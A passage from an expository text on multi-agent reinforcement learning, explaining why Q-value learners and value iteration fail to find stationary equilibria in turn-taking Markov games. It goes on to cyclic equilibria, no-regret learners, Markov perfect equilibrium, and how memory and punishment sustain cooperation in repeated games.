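p × (3 + 3/4 × 4) + (1 − p) × (0 + 3/4 × 16/3) = 4 + 2p,

so p = 2/3. These are the only probabilities that work, so the stationary equilibrium is unique. The players' values are (4, 16/3) in state 1 and (16/3, 4) in state 2.

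Player 1 randomises because any probability of sending other than the equilibrium one would give player 2 a strict preference for one of its actions, and the strategies would no longer form an equilibrium. This differs from games such as rock-paper-scissors, where players randomise to keep their next move secret. Here the players never move at the same time, and each sees what the other has done before it acts.

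### What the Q-values leave out

The equilibrium values give the following Q-values:

| State and action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

In each state, both actions have a Q-value of 4 for the player who chooses. The tie makes that player willing to randomise, but it does not determine the probabilities. If we treat state 1 as a one-shot game with these payoffs, player 1 can send with any probability from 0 to 1 in equilibrium, but only a probability of 2/3 is part of an equilibrium of the whole game.

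One might hope to find the missing probability by some cleverer calculation on the same table. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005), in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, rule this out with a family of variations on the game. They add a number x to two of player 1's rewards, the one for sending in state 1 and the one it gets when player 2 keeps in state 2. Player 1's value in state 2 becomes 16/3 − 4x/3. In each of the two affected Q-values, the reward rises by x and the discounted future value falls by 3/4 × 4x/3 = x, so the Q-value stays the same. But player 2 must now send with probability 5/12 + x/3 to keep player 1 indifferent. With x = 1, the two games compare as follows:

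| | Original game | Altered game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward for sending in state 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1's reward when player 2 keeps in state 2 | 3 | 4 |
| All eight Q-values | as above | the same |
| Probability that player 1 sends | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability that player 2 sends | 5/12 | 3/4 |
| Player 1's value in state 2 | 16/3 | 4 |

An algorithm that computes strategies from Q-values alone must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong about at least one of them. For example, if player 2 sends with probability 5/12 in the altered game, player 1 does best to always send, and player 2 should then always send too. Greenwald and colleagues give −1 < x < 7/4 as a range in which the game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium, so infinitely many such games have identical Q-values.

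Theorem 1 in the paper by Zinkevich and colleagues extends this to all NoSDE games. For every such game, there is another with the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards. Each game has a unique stationary equilibrium, and the two equilibria have the same Q-values but different strategies and state values. More exploration or a better learning rate would not help a learner, since the theorem applies even when its Q-values are exact.

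A footnote to the theorem suggests that storing state values alongside the Q-values and deriving strategies from both might solve this problem. Zinkevich and colleagues knew of no algorithm that did this and left the idea for others to pursue. It works in the keep-or-send game, where player 2's value in state 1 is 16/3 and its Q-values there are 6 if player 1 sends and 4 if player 1 keeps. These Q-values average to 16/3 only if player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

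Hansen and Nie (2025) show in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the same calculation works in every two-player turn-taking game. They start from the state values of a stationary equilibrium and compute the value of each action. In each state they keep only the actions that are best for the player who chooses, then look for probabilities on those actions that make the other player's average value equal that player's state value. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the probabilities quickly.

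Finding the right state values is hard. Hansen and Nie prove that computing a stationary equilibrium of these games is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot two-player game. That problem always has a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it. Computing a stationary equilibrium remains hard even if the players strictly alternate, have at most two actions in each state and accept an approximate equilibrium. In their version, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 1/2, the problem is hard for any permitted error below about 0.0006. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium may have irrational probabilities even when every number defining the game is rational.

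The footnote's idea therefore addresses only the last step, getting probabilities from values, and leaves most of the problem unsolved. Some later algorithms store the set of all values that equilibria can achieve from each state, instead of a single value.

### Why value iteration goes round in circles

Theorem 1 concerns a learner that already has the equilibrium Q-values. The multi-player versions of Q-learning usually don't reach these values in a NoSDE game. This is easiest to see with value iteration, the planning counterpart of Q-learning for games with known rewards and transitions. Value iteration repeats the same steps as Shapley's method, but may solve the stage games by a different rule, such as picking a Nash or correlated equilibrium.

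In a turn-taking game, solving a stage game just means finding the best action for the player who chooses. Nash and correlated equilibrium therefore lead to the same update unless two actions tie. The table shows what happens in the keep-or-send game if all values start at zero. It gives each player's Q-values in the state where that player chooses.

| Round | Player 1: keep | Player 1: send | Player 2: keep | Player 2: send | Best actions (player 1, player 2) |
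|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Keep, keep |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0 | Send, keep |
| 3 | 2.69 | 3.94 | 2.31 | 2.81 | Send, send |
| 4 | 3.95 | 1.27 | 3.11 | 3.23 | Keep, send |
| 5 | 3.96 | 2.21 | 3.43 | 2.43 | Keep, keep |
| 6 | 3.97 | 3.91 | 3.57 | 1.82 | Keep, keep |
| 7 | 3.98 | 5.18 | 3.68 | 1.36 | Send, keep |

In round 1 the future is worth nothing, so both players keep. This makes state 2 worth 3 to player 1, so in round 2 player 1 prefers to send, which is worth 3/4 × 3 = 2.25. Player 2 then gets 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 3.75 in state 1, so in round 3 player 2 also prefers to send, which is worth 3/4 × 3.75 = 2.81. Once player 2 sends, state 2 is no longer worth enough to player 1 to justify sending, so player 1 goes back to keeping in round 4, and player 2 does the same in round 5.

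Rounds 7 to 11 repeat the choices of rounds 2 to 6, and this five-round cycle continues forever. Player 1's choice in round 6 is the closest, with keeping beating sending by 0.0625, and the margin is the same in every later cycle. Because two actions never tie, how an algorithm chooses among equilibria makes no difference. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that if the values start at zero in this game, no rule that picks a stage-game equilibrium can make them converge to those of the stationary equilibrium. For the utilitarian rule, they prove the same for every NoSDE game and every set of starting values.

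These results do not cover Friend-or-Foe-Q, because its two rules do not always pick an equilibrium of the stage game. The corresponding versions of value iteration converge, but to deterministic strategies that are not in equilibrium. Under the foe rule, player 1 expects player 2 to send the game straight back, and player 2 expects player 1 never to send. So both keep, although player 1 would get 9 instead of 4 by sending. Under the friend rule, player 1 sends because it expects player 2 to keep, and player 2 sends because it expects player 1 to send. They pass the game back and forth, and player 1 gets nothing instead of the 9 it expected.

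### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed using the cycling. Each round of value iteration produces choices that are best if the players follow the previous round's choices on the next step. If the players go through these sets of choices in reverse order, each set is therefore a best response to what comes after it. Once the sequence repeats, the players can cycle through it forever.

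Such a rotation through stationary strategies is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating in any state at any stage of the list. In the correlated version, the referee keeps track of the stage and can use a different distribution at each one. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium with a list of length one.

With the reversed list, play in the keep-or-send game settles into a pattern. Player 2 keeps for three steps in state 2 and then sends, and player 1 immediately sends back.

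| Step | State | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |

Player 2 is willing to send at step 4 because player 1 will send at step 5, which gives player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 is willing to send because player 2 will then keep for three steps. At its start, the cycle is worth about 9.10 to player 1 and 4.28 to player 2. The stationary equilibrium gives them 5.33 and 4 in the same state, so both prefer the cycle at that point.

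Neither player reacts to what the other does, though this may look like an exchange of favours. Suppose player 1 keeps at step 5. It earns 1, and the schedule moves on to the next stage, where player 1 sends. By the time the game reaches state 2, one of player 2's three keeps has passed. Player 1's value from step 5 onwards falls from 6.82 to 5.57 because it has missed part of the time when state 2 gives a high reward. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, player 2 does not punish player 1 for keeping, because player 2's choices depend only on the state and the clock. The same game has further equilibria in strategies that depend on past actions.

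For NoSDE games, Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration with the utilitarian rule always finds an exact cyclic equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. In other games they look for two rounds, k apart, whose state values differ by at most ε. Such rounds must turn up eventually because the values stay within fixed bounds. If the players cycle through the k strategies in between, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. For a cycle of five with γ = 3/4, this is slightly less than ε. They could not say how many rounds this takes in general, or how long the cycle will be.

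The cycle can be very long when players are patient. In later slides, Zinkevich and colleagues consider a game in which each player, in its own state, can either end the game or send it to the other's state. The rewards are 1 and −2 if player 1 ends the game, and 2 and −1 if player 2 does. Player 1 would like to wait for player 2 to quit, and player 2 would like to put off its loss. The game has a cyclic equilibrium of length 4 when γ = 2/3 and length 8 when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.999999 the length is 693,149, and both players send in all but three of those stages. Such a long cycle is hardly practical, since the players must stay synchronized.

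Game theorists already knew that some games have cyclic equilibria but no stationary ones. In 1997 Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze described a three-player game without discounting that has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. In each round every player either continues or quits, and the game ends when anyone quits. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player (2 after 1, 3 after 2, 1 after 3) gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. If nobody ever quits, all three get 0.

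The game has a cyclic equilibrium in which the players take turns. In each round, one player quits with probability 1/2 while the others continue. Let a be the expected payoff of the player whose turn it is, b that of the player who goes next, and c that of the last in line. Then

a = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × c, b = 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × a, c = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × b,

which gives a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. The player whose turn it is gets 1 if it quits and also expects 1 if it continues, since it then becomes last in line. It is therefore willing to randomise. The payoffs for simultaneous quitting are such that nobody else gains by quitting out of turn. Fink and Takahashi's theorem does not apply here because it needs discounting. In the keep-or-send game a stationary equilibrium does exist, and the trouble is that value iteration cannot find it.

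### Equilibria that depend on the clock are easier to compute

The rounds of value iteration are useful even without a repeating pattern. The strategies from thirty rounds on the keep-or-send game, played in reverse order, form an exact equilibrium of a game that stops after thirty steps. If the game goes on, everything after step 30 is worth at most 0.75³⁰ × 12, or about 0.002, to either player. A deviation can therefore gain at most that much if the players use equilibrium strategies of some kind afterwards, and hardly more whatever they do.

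*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) extends this kind of backward calculation to turn-taking games in general. It shows that time-dependent equilibria can be found in polynomial time if the discount factor is not too close to 1. It also proves that finding stationary equilibria of the same games is PPAD-hard, even with a constant discount factor, so no efficient algorithm is known for that problem. In a single-player decision process, by contrast, the player loses nothing by using only stationary strategies.

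*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws a broader conclusion from Theorem 1 and later hardness results: dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, "has no general-sum sequential counterpart" outside specially structured games. This is too sweeping unless it refers only to stationary equilibria. Dynamic programming produces the reversed list in the keep-or-send game, and that list is an equilibrium.

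### How often value iteration fails

A few hand-made games could be rare exceptions, so Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on randomly generated games. Each reward was a whole number between 0 and 99, each joint action led to one randomly chosen next state, and γ was 0.75. They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds and counted it as converged if no state value changed by more than 0.0001 in the last round. They also checked whether the values had entered a cycle of at most 100 rounds.

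The first set contained turn-taking games with two to five states and two to ten actions for the player who chooses, with 1,000 games for each combination. Value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in a minority of them. In 48 per cent of these failures, the game had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. Such games made up as many as 5 per cent of all the games in a set. The other failures are more damaging to the algorithm, because value iteration missed a deterministic stationary equilibrium that existed. If cycles of up to 100 rounds count as convergence, value iteration converged in 99.99 per cent of the games.

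The games in the second set had up to ten states, and both players chose at the same time from two or three actions each. Zinkevich and colleagues generated 100 games of each size and tried eight ways of solving the stage games: the friend and foe rules, a utilitarian choice of Nash equilibrium, and five rules for choosing correlated equilibria. In 26 per cent of the largest games, which had ten states and three actions, none of the eight converged to a stationary equilibrium. Failures became more common as the number of states grew, because a larger game is more likely to contain a group of states whose values cycle. The utilitarian correlated rule reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99 per cent of games.

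These figures depend on how the games were generated. Random rewards and transitions have little of the structure of a market or a soccer match, and a discount factor of 0.75 keeps cycles short. Greenwald and colleagues report that value iteration also reached cyclic equilibria in a less artificial setting, a model of online sellers that set prices automatically.

### No-regret learners in the same game

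Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, later used the keep-or-send game to test a different kind of algorithm, which places a separate "no-regret" learner in each state. Such a learner adjusts its action probabilities so that, in the long run, its average reward is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. Its rewards here are the current Q-values, which the algorithm updates using the players' current probabilities in the next state.

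Nash-Q computes its strategy from the latest Q-values alone, whereas this learner also uses running totals of how well each action has done. The difference matters for Theorem 1 because these totals can contain information that the final Q-values lack.

Kash and colleagues tried six no-regret learners. With all six, the average Q-values approached the correct equilibrium values and player 1's average probability of sending settled, but only two settled on the correct probability of 2/3. The other four had the right Q-values but the wrong strategy, which is the gap that Theorem 1 describes, and their current strategies kept cycling.

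One of the two successful learners was a new method called regret matching++. For each action, it adds up the amounts by which that action would have beaten the current strategy, and ignores the rounds in which the action would have done worse. The other, optimistic multiplicative weights, gives extra weight to the most recent values, treating them as a forecast of the next ones. With both methods, the current strategies and their averages converged. Optimistic multiplicative weights normally counts the latest values twice, but in this game its current strategy cycled unless they were counted three or more times, which is more than its theory calls for.

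Kash and colleagues believed this was the first time an algorithm of this kind had reached the stationary equilibrium of a NoSDE game. They have no proof that it will do so in other general-sum Markov games, since their convergence theorem covers only single-player decision processes and a few extensions. Each learner also had access to the other's current strategy during training, an advantage that independent players would lack.

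## What stationary strategies cannot express

Even an algorithm that found a stationary equilibrium in every Markov game would miss outcomes that all players prefer. The stationary equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is easy to find, unlike that of the keep-or-send game, but it gives each player 1 per round when both could get 3.

### The same future in every cell

The repeated dilemma has one state, so every round begins in that state whatever the players did before. If their strategies are stationary, the future is worth the same amount V to a player after every joint action, and each cell of that player's stage game is the current reward plus γV. Adding the same constant to every cell doesn't change the differences between actions, so defecting in the stage game is better than cooperating by exactly 1 for every γ, even when γ = 0.999 and permanent cooperation is worth 3,000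 to each player while permanent defection is worth 1,000.

Optimistic starting values don't produce cooperation. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the players begin with V = 30, the true value of permanent cooperation. The entry for mutual cooperation is then 3 + 27 = 30, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 + 27 = 31. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, worth 1 + 27 = 28. The next two rounds of value iteration give 26.2 and 24.58, and the value falls towards 10. Nash-Q and Correlated-Q both settle at 10, since mutual defection is also the only correlated equilibrium.

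The same argument covers every repeated game. As Garrido-Merchán observes, the stationary equilibria of a repeated game are exactly the strategies that play a one-shot equilibrium at every step. If strategies can also depend on time, V can change from round to round, but it is still the same in every cell within a round, so the players can only switch between one-shot equilibria on a schedule. Since the prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, they still defect in every round.

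Grim trigger makes the future depend on the cell. If both players use it and nobody has defected yet, the future is worth 30 after mutual cooperation and 10 after anything else. With γ = 0.9 the table becomes:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to cooperation, by 30 to 13. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the table, so the threat makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. To produce these numbers, a player needs two different values of V, one for histories without a defection and one for the rest. Garrido-Merchán concludes that cooperation rates in repeated dilemmas reflect the learners' memory and discount factor at least as much as their learning algorithm.

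### The keep-or-send game with memory

Strategies with memory also improve on the stationary equilibrium in games with more than one state. In the keep-or-send game, the discount factor is γ = 3/4, and a player who keeps in its own state earns 1. Player 1 earns 3 whenever player 2 keeps, and player 2 earns 3 whenever player 1 sends.

Suppose the players agree that player 1 will send once and player 2 will then keep forever. Starting from state 1, player 1 gets 3/4 × 12 = 9 and player 2 gets 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6, both more than the 4 and 16/3 they get in the stationary equilibrium. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 does better to return the game and collect another 3. Returning it even once raises player 2's value in state 2 from 4 to 4.5.

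A threat can remove player 2's gain from sending the game back. If player 2 ever does so, both players switch permanently to the stationary equilibrium. Sending back is then worth 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 to player 2, the same as keeping. Player 1 also has no reason to deviate, because keeping for a step before sending would lower its value from 9 to 1 + 3/4 × 9 = 7.75.

The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but player 2 gains nothing by following it. A shorter punishment gives player 2 a reason to follow the plan. After a send-back, player 1 keeps for one step, during which player 2 earns nothing, and then sends again as if the send-back had not happened. Sending back is now worth 3/4 × 3/4 × 6 = 3.375 to player 2, less than the 4 it gets by keeping.

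Player 1 would now rather send at once, which is worth 9, than carry out the punishment, which is worth 7.75. The plan therefore also requires both players to revert permanently to the stationary equilibrium if player 1 skips the punishment. Sending at once is then worth only 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 to player 1. The table covers every possible situation, with values for the player who chooses.

| Situation | Planned action | Value of following the plan | Value of departing once |
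|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, no punishment due | Player 1 sends | 9 | 7.75 |
| State 2, no reversion | Player 2 keeps | 4 | 3.375 |
| State 1, just after a send-back | Player 1 keeps for one step | 7.75 | 4 |
| State 1, after reversion | Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 | 4 | 4 |
| State 2, after reversion | Player 2 sends with probability 5/12 | 4 | 4 |

Checking single departures is enough because, with the other player's plan fixed, each player faces an ordinary decision process whose states are these five situations. For example, if player 2 sent back at every opportunity, player 2 would get about 2.92.

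Three of the five situations occur in state 1, so a stationary strategy has to treat them alike and cannot distinguish the start of the game from the aftermath of a betrayal. Player 2 exploits player 1 if player 1 always sends, but by always keeping, player 1 gives up the 9 it could have had. The stationary equilibrium's probability of 2/3 is a compromise between these two strategies, and both players lose some payoff as a result.

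| Equilibrium, starting from state 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 4 | 5.33 |
| Cyclic, starting where player 1 sends | 6.82 | 6.21 |
| With the threat | 9 | 6 |

Player 2 does slightly worse with threats than in the five-step cycle that Zinkevich and colleagues found by value iteration, but both players do better with either threats or the cycle than in the stationary equilibrium.

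### When the state records the past

The contents of the state determine what a stationary strategy can express. Suppose two boats share a fishing ground and the state is the size of the fish stock. A stationary strategy could be to fish lightly while the stock is high and as heavily as possible once it is low. If one boat overfishes, the stock falls and the other boat starts fishing heavily, which may deter overfishing. But the strategy depends only on the stock, so a disease that killed the fish would trigger the same punishment.

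The rules of a game can also punish defection through a change of state. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) uses a game that continues as long as both players cooperate and ends as soon as either defects. With the dilemma rewards used here and the paper's discount factor of 2/3, permanent cooperation is worth 9, while a player who defects gets 4 and then nothing. The stationary strategy "always cooperate" is an equilibrium here because the state "game over" records that somebody defected.

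The simplest way to give a stationary strategy memory is to include past actions in the state. If the state of the repeated dilemma includes the last joint action, tit-for-tat and Pavlov both become stationary. Recording the action has no effect unless the strategy uses it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proves that a stationary policy that can react to a rival's last action cannot punish if its action probabilities are the same after a deviation as after cooperation.

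In the dilemma, suppose player 2 cooperates with probability p if player 1 cooperated in the last round and with probability q if it defected. Cooperating lowers player 1's immediate reward by 1, and player 2's cooperation always raises player 1's reward by 3, so cooperating now adds 3(p − q) to player 1's expected reward in the next round. Player 1 therefore gains by cooperating only if 3γ(p − q) is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, p must exceed q by more than 0.37. If player 2 cooperates 90 per cent of the time after cooperation and 60 per cent of the time after defection, its reaction is too weak to deter defection.

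If the state contained the whole history, every strategy would be stationary. Garrido-Merchán treats this as an exact equivalence with little practical use, because the number of states grows exponentially. The dilemma has four joint actions, so after ten rounds it has 4¹⁰, or more than a million, possible histories. A Q-learner that kept a separate entry for each history would never visit the same state twice in a single play of the game.

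In some games the physical state already contains much of what a player would want to remember. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The state consists of the two capabilities and the safety threshold, so a stationary strategy can respond to a rival's lead.

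Fudenberg and Koh study a "pacing" strategy in which a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at the threshold's speed. A firm that breaks away gains a lead, but its rival's pursuit limits how long the lead can last. The rival responds to the gap itself, and would respond the same way if the firms had started the game that far apart. Once they are level again, the state doesn't show which of them broke away. The rival must also be able to see the gap. If firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and pacing is harder to sustain.

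### Why a step counter is not enough

Adding the step number to the state enlarges it without recording how the players behaved. If the game has a known last step, the counter can even do harm, because players can use it to work out when threats no longer matter. In Gan and Majumdar's game, if play stops after a fixed number of steps, both players defect in the last one. In the step before, cooperating against a cooperator earns 3 plus at most γ from the last step, which is less than the 4 from defecting, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the players never cooperate, however long the game is, although cooperation is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

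In the keep-or-send game, strategies that depend on the step number come closer to expressing a threat. Suppose the game starts in state 1. Player 1's schedule is to send at step 1 and keep in state 1 at every later step, and player 2's is to always keep. If player 2 sends the game back, it earns nothing from then on, so these schedules form a Nash equilibrium with payoffs of 9 and 6. The players can tell that someone has deviated if the game is in state 1 after step 1.

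But player 1 would not carry out this threat. After a send-back, it expects player 2 to keep from then on, as scheduled, so sending again is worth 9 and keeping for ever only 4. For the threat to be credible, player 2 would have to behave differently in state 2 after a betrayal. A strategy that depends only on the state and the step number cannot do this, because both can be the same whether or not a betrayal has happened. So no subgame-perfect equilibrium in time-dependent strategies can have player 1 send once and player 2 keep for ever.

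*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) gives an example in which the state is only the date. In each period, a new player chooses whether to pay 1 to give the previous player 2. In the only equilibrium where strategies depend only on the date, nobody pays, because paying cannot influence what the next player does.

Now suppose that each player sees how many of the last two players paid. The rule "pay if both did, otherwise don't" is then an equilibrium in which everyone pays 1 and receives 2. If a player refuses, the next player sees at most one payment and also refuses. The count is enough to support this equilibrium, even though a player who sees one payment can't tell which of the two made it.

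Experiments with learners give a similar result, though the reason is less clear. In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) trained two independent Q-learners on a 20-step game in which they took turns deciding whether to help. Helping lowered the helper's reward by 1 and raised the other player's by 100. The state showed whose turn it was and the step number. After 5,000 episodes, neither player ever helped, and both earned 0.

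Lu and colleagues then added each player's balance of a virtual currency to the state. Both players started with one unit, and on each player's turn, the other could pay one unit for help. With this addition, the players helped on every turn, and each earned 990 per episode.

A money balance is a compact record of the past, because a player who has spent its unit can get another only by helping. But the contract also commits a player who accepts payment to help. Without that commitment, the last player to move would refuse, and by backward induction players would refuse at every earlier step too, even if both remembered everything. The experiment doesn't test the record and the commitment separately, so it doesn't show that a record alone is enough.

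### The case for ignoring the past

Economists often use Markov perfect equilibrium despite what it leaves out. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defends the practice and gives a general definition of the state, which earlier work had mostly chosen case by case.

Maskin and Tirole group two histories together if they leave each player with the same possible actions and the same preferences over future plans, provided the other players also treat the two histories alike. The states are the groups in the coarsest grouping that meets this condition. A fish stock is part of the state because it affects future catches. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, past actions don't affect future rewards, so there is only one state. Adding the last action to the description of the game doesn't change this, so tit-for-tat is still not a Markov strategy under their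 definition.

Several of their arguments are practical. Dynamic games often have so many equilibria that a model predicts very little, and the Markov restriction removes many of these equilibria. It also lets researchers separate the effect of a state variable, such as a firm's capacity, from the effects of threats and reputations. Markov models have fewer parameters to estimate and are easier to simulate, and researchers can test whether the restriction fits the data.

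Maskin and Tirole also defend the restriction on principle. They argue that Markov strategies are the simplest strategies consistent with rationality, since no player pays attention to a past event merely because the others do. The restriction takes the idea that "bygones are bygones" further than subgame perfection does. If players have the same actions and preferences in two situations, they should behave the same way in both. On this view, player 1 in the keep-or-send game should behave the same way in state 1 before and after a betrayal.

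A third principle is that minor causes should have minor effects. This raises a difficulty because a tiny change to the rewards can make every detail of the past relevant to someone's payoff. Each history then becomes a separate state, and the Markov restriction excludes nothing. Maskin and Tirole therefore look for equilibria of the altered game that are close to the Markov equilibria of the original, and they prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games with finitely many steps and actions.

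Bhaskar and colleagues thought the strategic reasons for the restriction were still limited, and they gave one for games in which players move one at a time. Their example is a chain store that faces a new potential competitor each period. If the competitor enters, the store can fight or accommodate it. The store remembers everything, but each competitor knows only what happened in the previous period. Suppose competitors enter after an accommodation and otherwise stay out. A patient store would then fight every entrant. But if the store always fights, a competitor should stay out even after seeing an accommodation, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

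The threat can survive in a weaker form if the store and its competitors are all indifferent between their actions. The store fights with probability 1/2 whatever has happened, which leaves each competitor indifferent between entering and staying out. Competitors can then enter more often after an accommodation, by just enough to make the store indifferent between fighting and accommodating. Bhaskar and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears when the players' payoffs are changed by small random amounts, each known only to the player concerned. A competitor then almost always strictly prefers one action, and because the store's behaviour doesn't depend on the past, the competitor's doesn't either.

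They call an equilibrium "purifiable" if it survives some such disturbance. They prove that when players move one at a time and at most one of them has an unlimited memory, every purifiable equilibrium is Markov, under a definition that also lets behaviour depend on the date. A player will react to a past event that no longer affects payoffs only if some later player will react to it too, and that player needs the same reason. This would have to continue for ever, which is impossible if memories are finite. An earlier version of the paper applies the argument to long-lived players who see everything but use finite-recall strategies.

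The theorem is directly relevant to the keep-or-send game, where the players also move one at a time. The first plan above depends on player 2 breaking a tie by keeping, so a slight private preference for sending would undermine it. The plan with the one-step punishment removes the tie but relies on a permanent reversion, so the players need a record that never expires. Bhaskar and colleagues accept that a threat can survive small disturbances if the state includes such a record, even a single mark showing that an event once happened.

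Bhaskar and colleagues' argument does not extend to players who move simultaneously, because each can then react to the past because the other is doing so at the same moment. In the repeated dilemma, consider the rule "cooperate if both players cooperated in the last round, otherwise defect". With γ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 30 and defecting is worth 13. After any other round, defecting is worth 10 and cooperating is worth 9. Neither player is ever indifferent, so small changes in payoffs do not alter the best choice, and the rule requires a memory of only one round. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore find the Markov assumption more plausible for decisions such as investment or market entry, which firms may make one after another, than for day-to-day price competition.

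### What the restriction costs

Ariel Rubinstein objected that stationary strategies make beliefs implausibly rigid. Suppose a bargainer's stationary strategy is to demand 50 per cent of a surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60 per cent in each of the first 17 periods. An opponent who believes the bargainer follows this strategy still expects a demand of 50 per cent in the next period. Maskin and Tirole reply that the example really describes players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the Markov concept for such games allows beliefs to change with experience. Their reply accounts for learning about another player, but it does not restore threats between players who already know each other's preferences.

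Lu and colleagues measure the loss in a game of two steps. Player A can first pay 0.1 to give player B a reward of 1. A coin toss then picks one of two states, and in either of them B can give A a reward of 9 at no cost to itself. B also receives 10 in one of the states, whatever anyone does. If B's choice can depend only on the state, A has no reason to pay. If B can remember, it can reward A only for having paid. The deterministic equilibria have these payoffs:

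| Strategies | Possible payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|
| Dependent on the state | (0, 5), (4.5, 5), (9, 5) |
| Dependent on the history | (0, 5), (4.5, 5), (9, 5), (4.4, 6), (8.9, 6) |

Memory adds the two outcomes in which B gets 6. This raises the best total from 14 to 14.9, though A would prefer the equilibrium in which B rewards it unconditionally. The example depends on B's indifference at the last step. If rewarding A reduced B's payoff by even 0.01, B would never do it, and the two classes of strategy would give the same result. Memory gives a lasting advantage only when players can carry out punishments later, as in the repeated dilemma, or when a player is indifferent between actions, as B is here.

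Memory can be useful even between players with opposed interests if they don't know the discount factor exactly. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) looks for strategies that perform well across a range of similar time preferences, and points to the Big Match, a game Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1, and player 1 guesses which. A correct guess earns player 1 a payoff of 1. The game continues as long as player 1 guesses 0, but the first time player 1 guesses 1, the payoff from that guess repeats forever.

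If player 1 knows γ, it can secure an average of 1/2 per step by guessing 1 with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at each step. This probability is about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99. But if player 1 uses that probability when γ is 0.999, an opponent who always picks 0 can hold player 1 to an average of about 0.09. The two discount factors are close in Neyman's sense, since no single step's share of the total weight differs by more than 0.01 between them. Strategies that depend on the opponent's past choices can secure close to 1/2 for all γ sufficiently close to 1.

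Neyman proves that every finite two-player zero-sum game has strategies that are robust in this way, but these strategies may have to depend on history. Stationary or time-dependent strategies are enough for a single decision-maker and for some special classes of games, including zero-sum games in which the players take turns. Shapley's result that stationary strategies suffice in zero-sum games therefore relies on knowing the discount factor precisely.

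There are also games in which players lose nothing by being restricted to stationary strategies. Fudenberg and Koh compare stationary equilibria with all subgame-perfect ones in their model of two AI firms. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is a stationary equilibrium, and no stationary equilibrium has the firms pacing forever from a level start at the safety threshold. If the firms' discounting also meets a further condition, they race forever from that start in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, so even the most elaborate threats could not slow them down. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stationary equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is a stationary equilibrium, and no subgame-perfect equilibrium, stationary or not, has the firms racing forever. In the repeated dilemma, by contrast, patient players can always cooperate, but only if they remember past play.

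## How punishment over many steps sustains cooperation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3, an immediate gain of 1. If the other player responds by defecting, the first defector gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2, in every round of mutual defection. The threat of this response deters defection if the later losses, after discounting, add up to at least as much as the gain.

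### The punishment inequality

Let g be the one-time gain from cheating and ℓ the loss in each punished round. If the punishment begins in the next round and lasts n rounds, cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ ℓ (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ).

For a punishment that never ends, the right-hand side is ℓγ/(1 − γ). Grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation in the running dilemma if 1 ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ), which holds when γ is at least 1/3. A punishment of one round requires 1 ≤ 2γ, so γ must be at least 1/2. Pavlov punishes for one round. After one player defects alone, both defect once, and because they then chose the same action, they return to cooperating.

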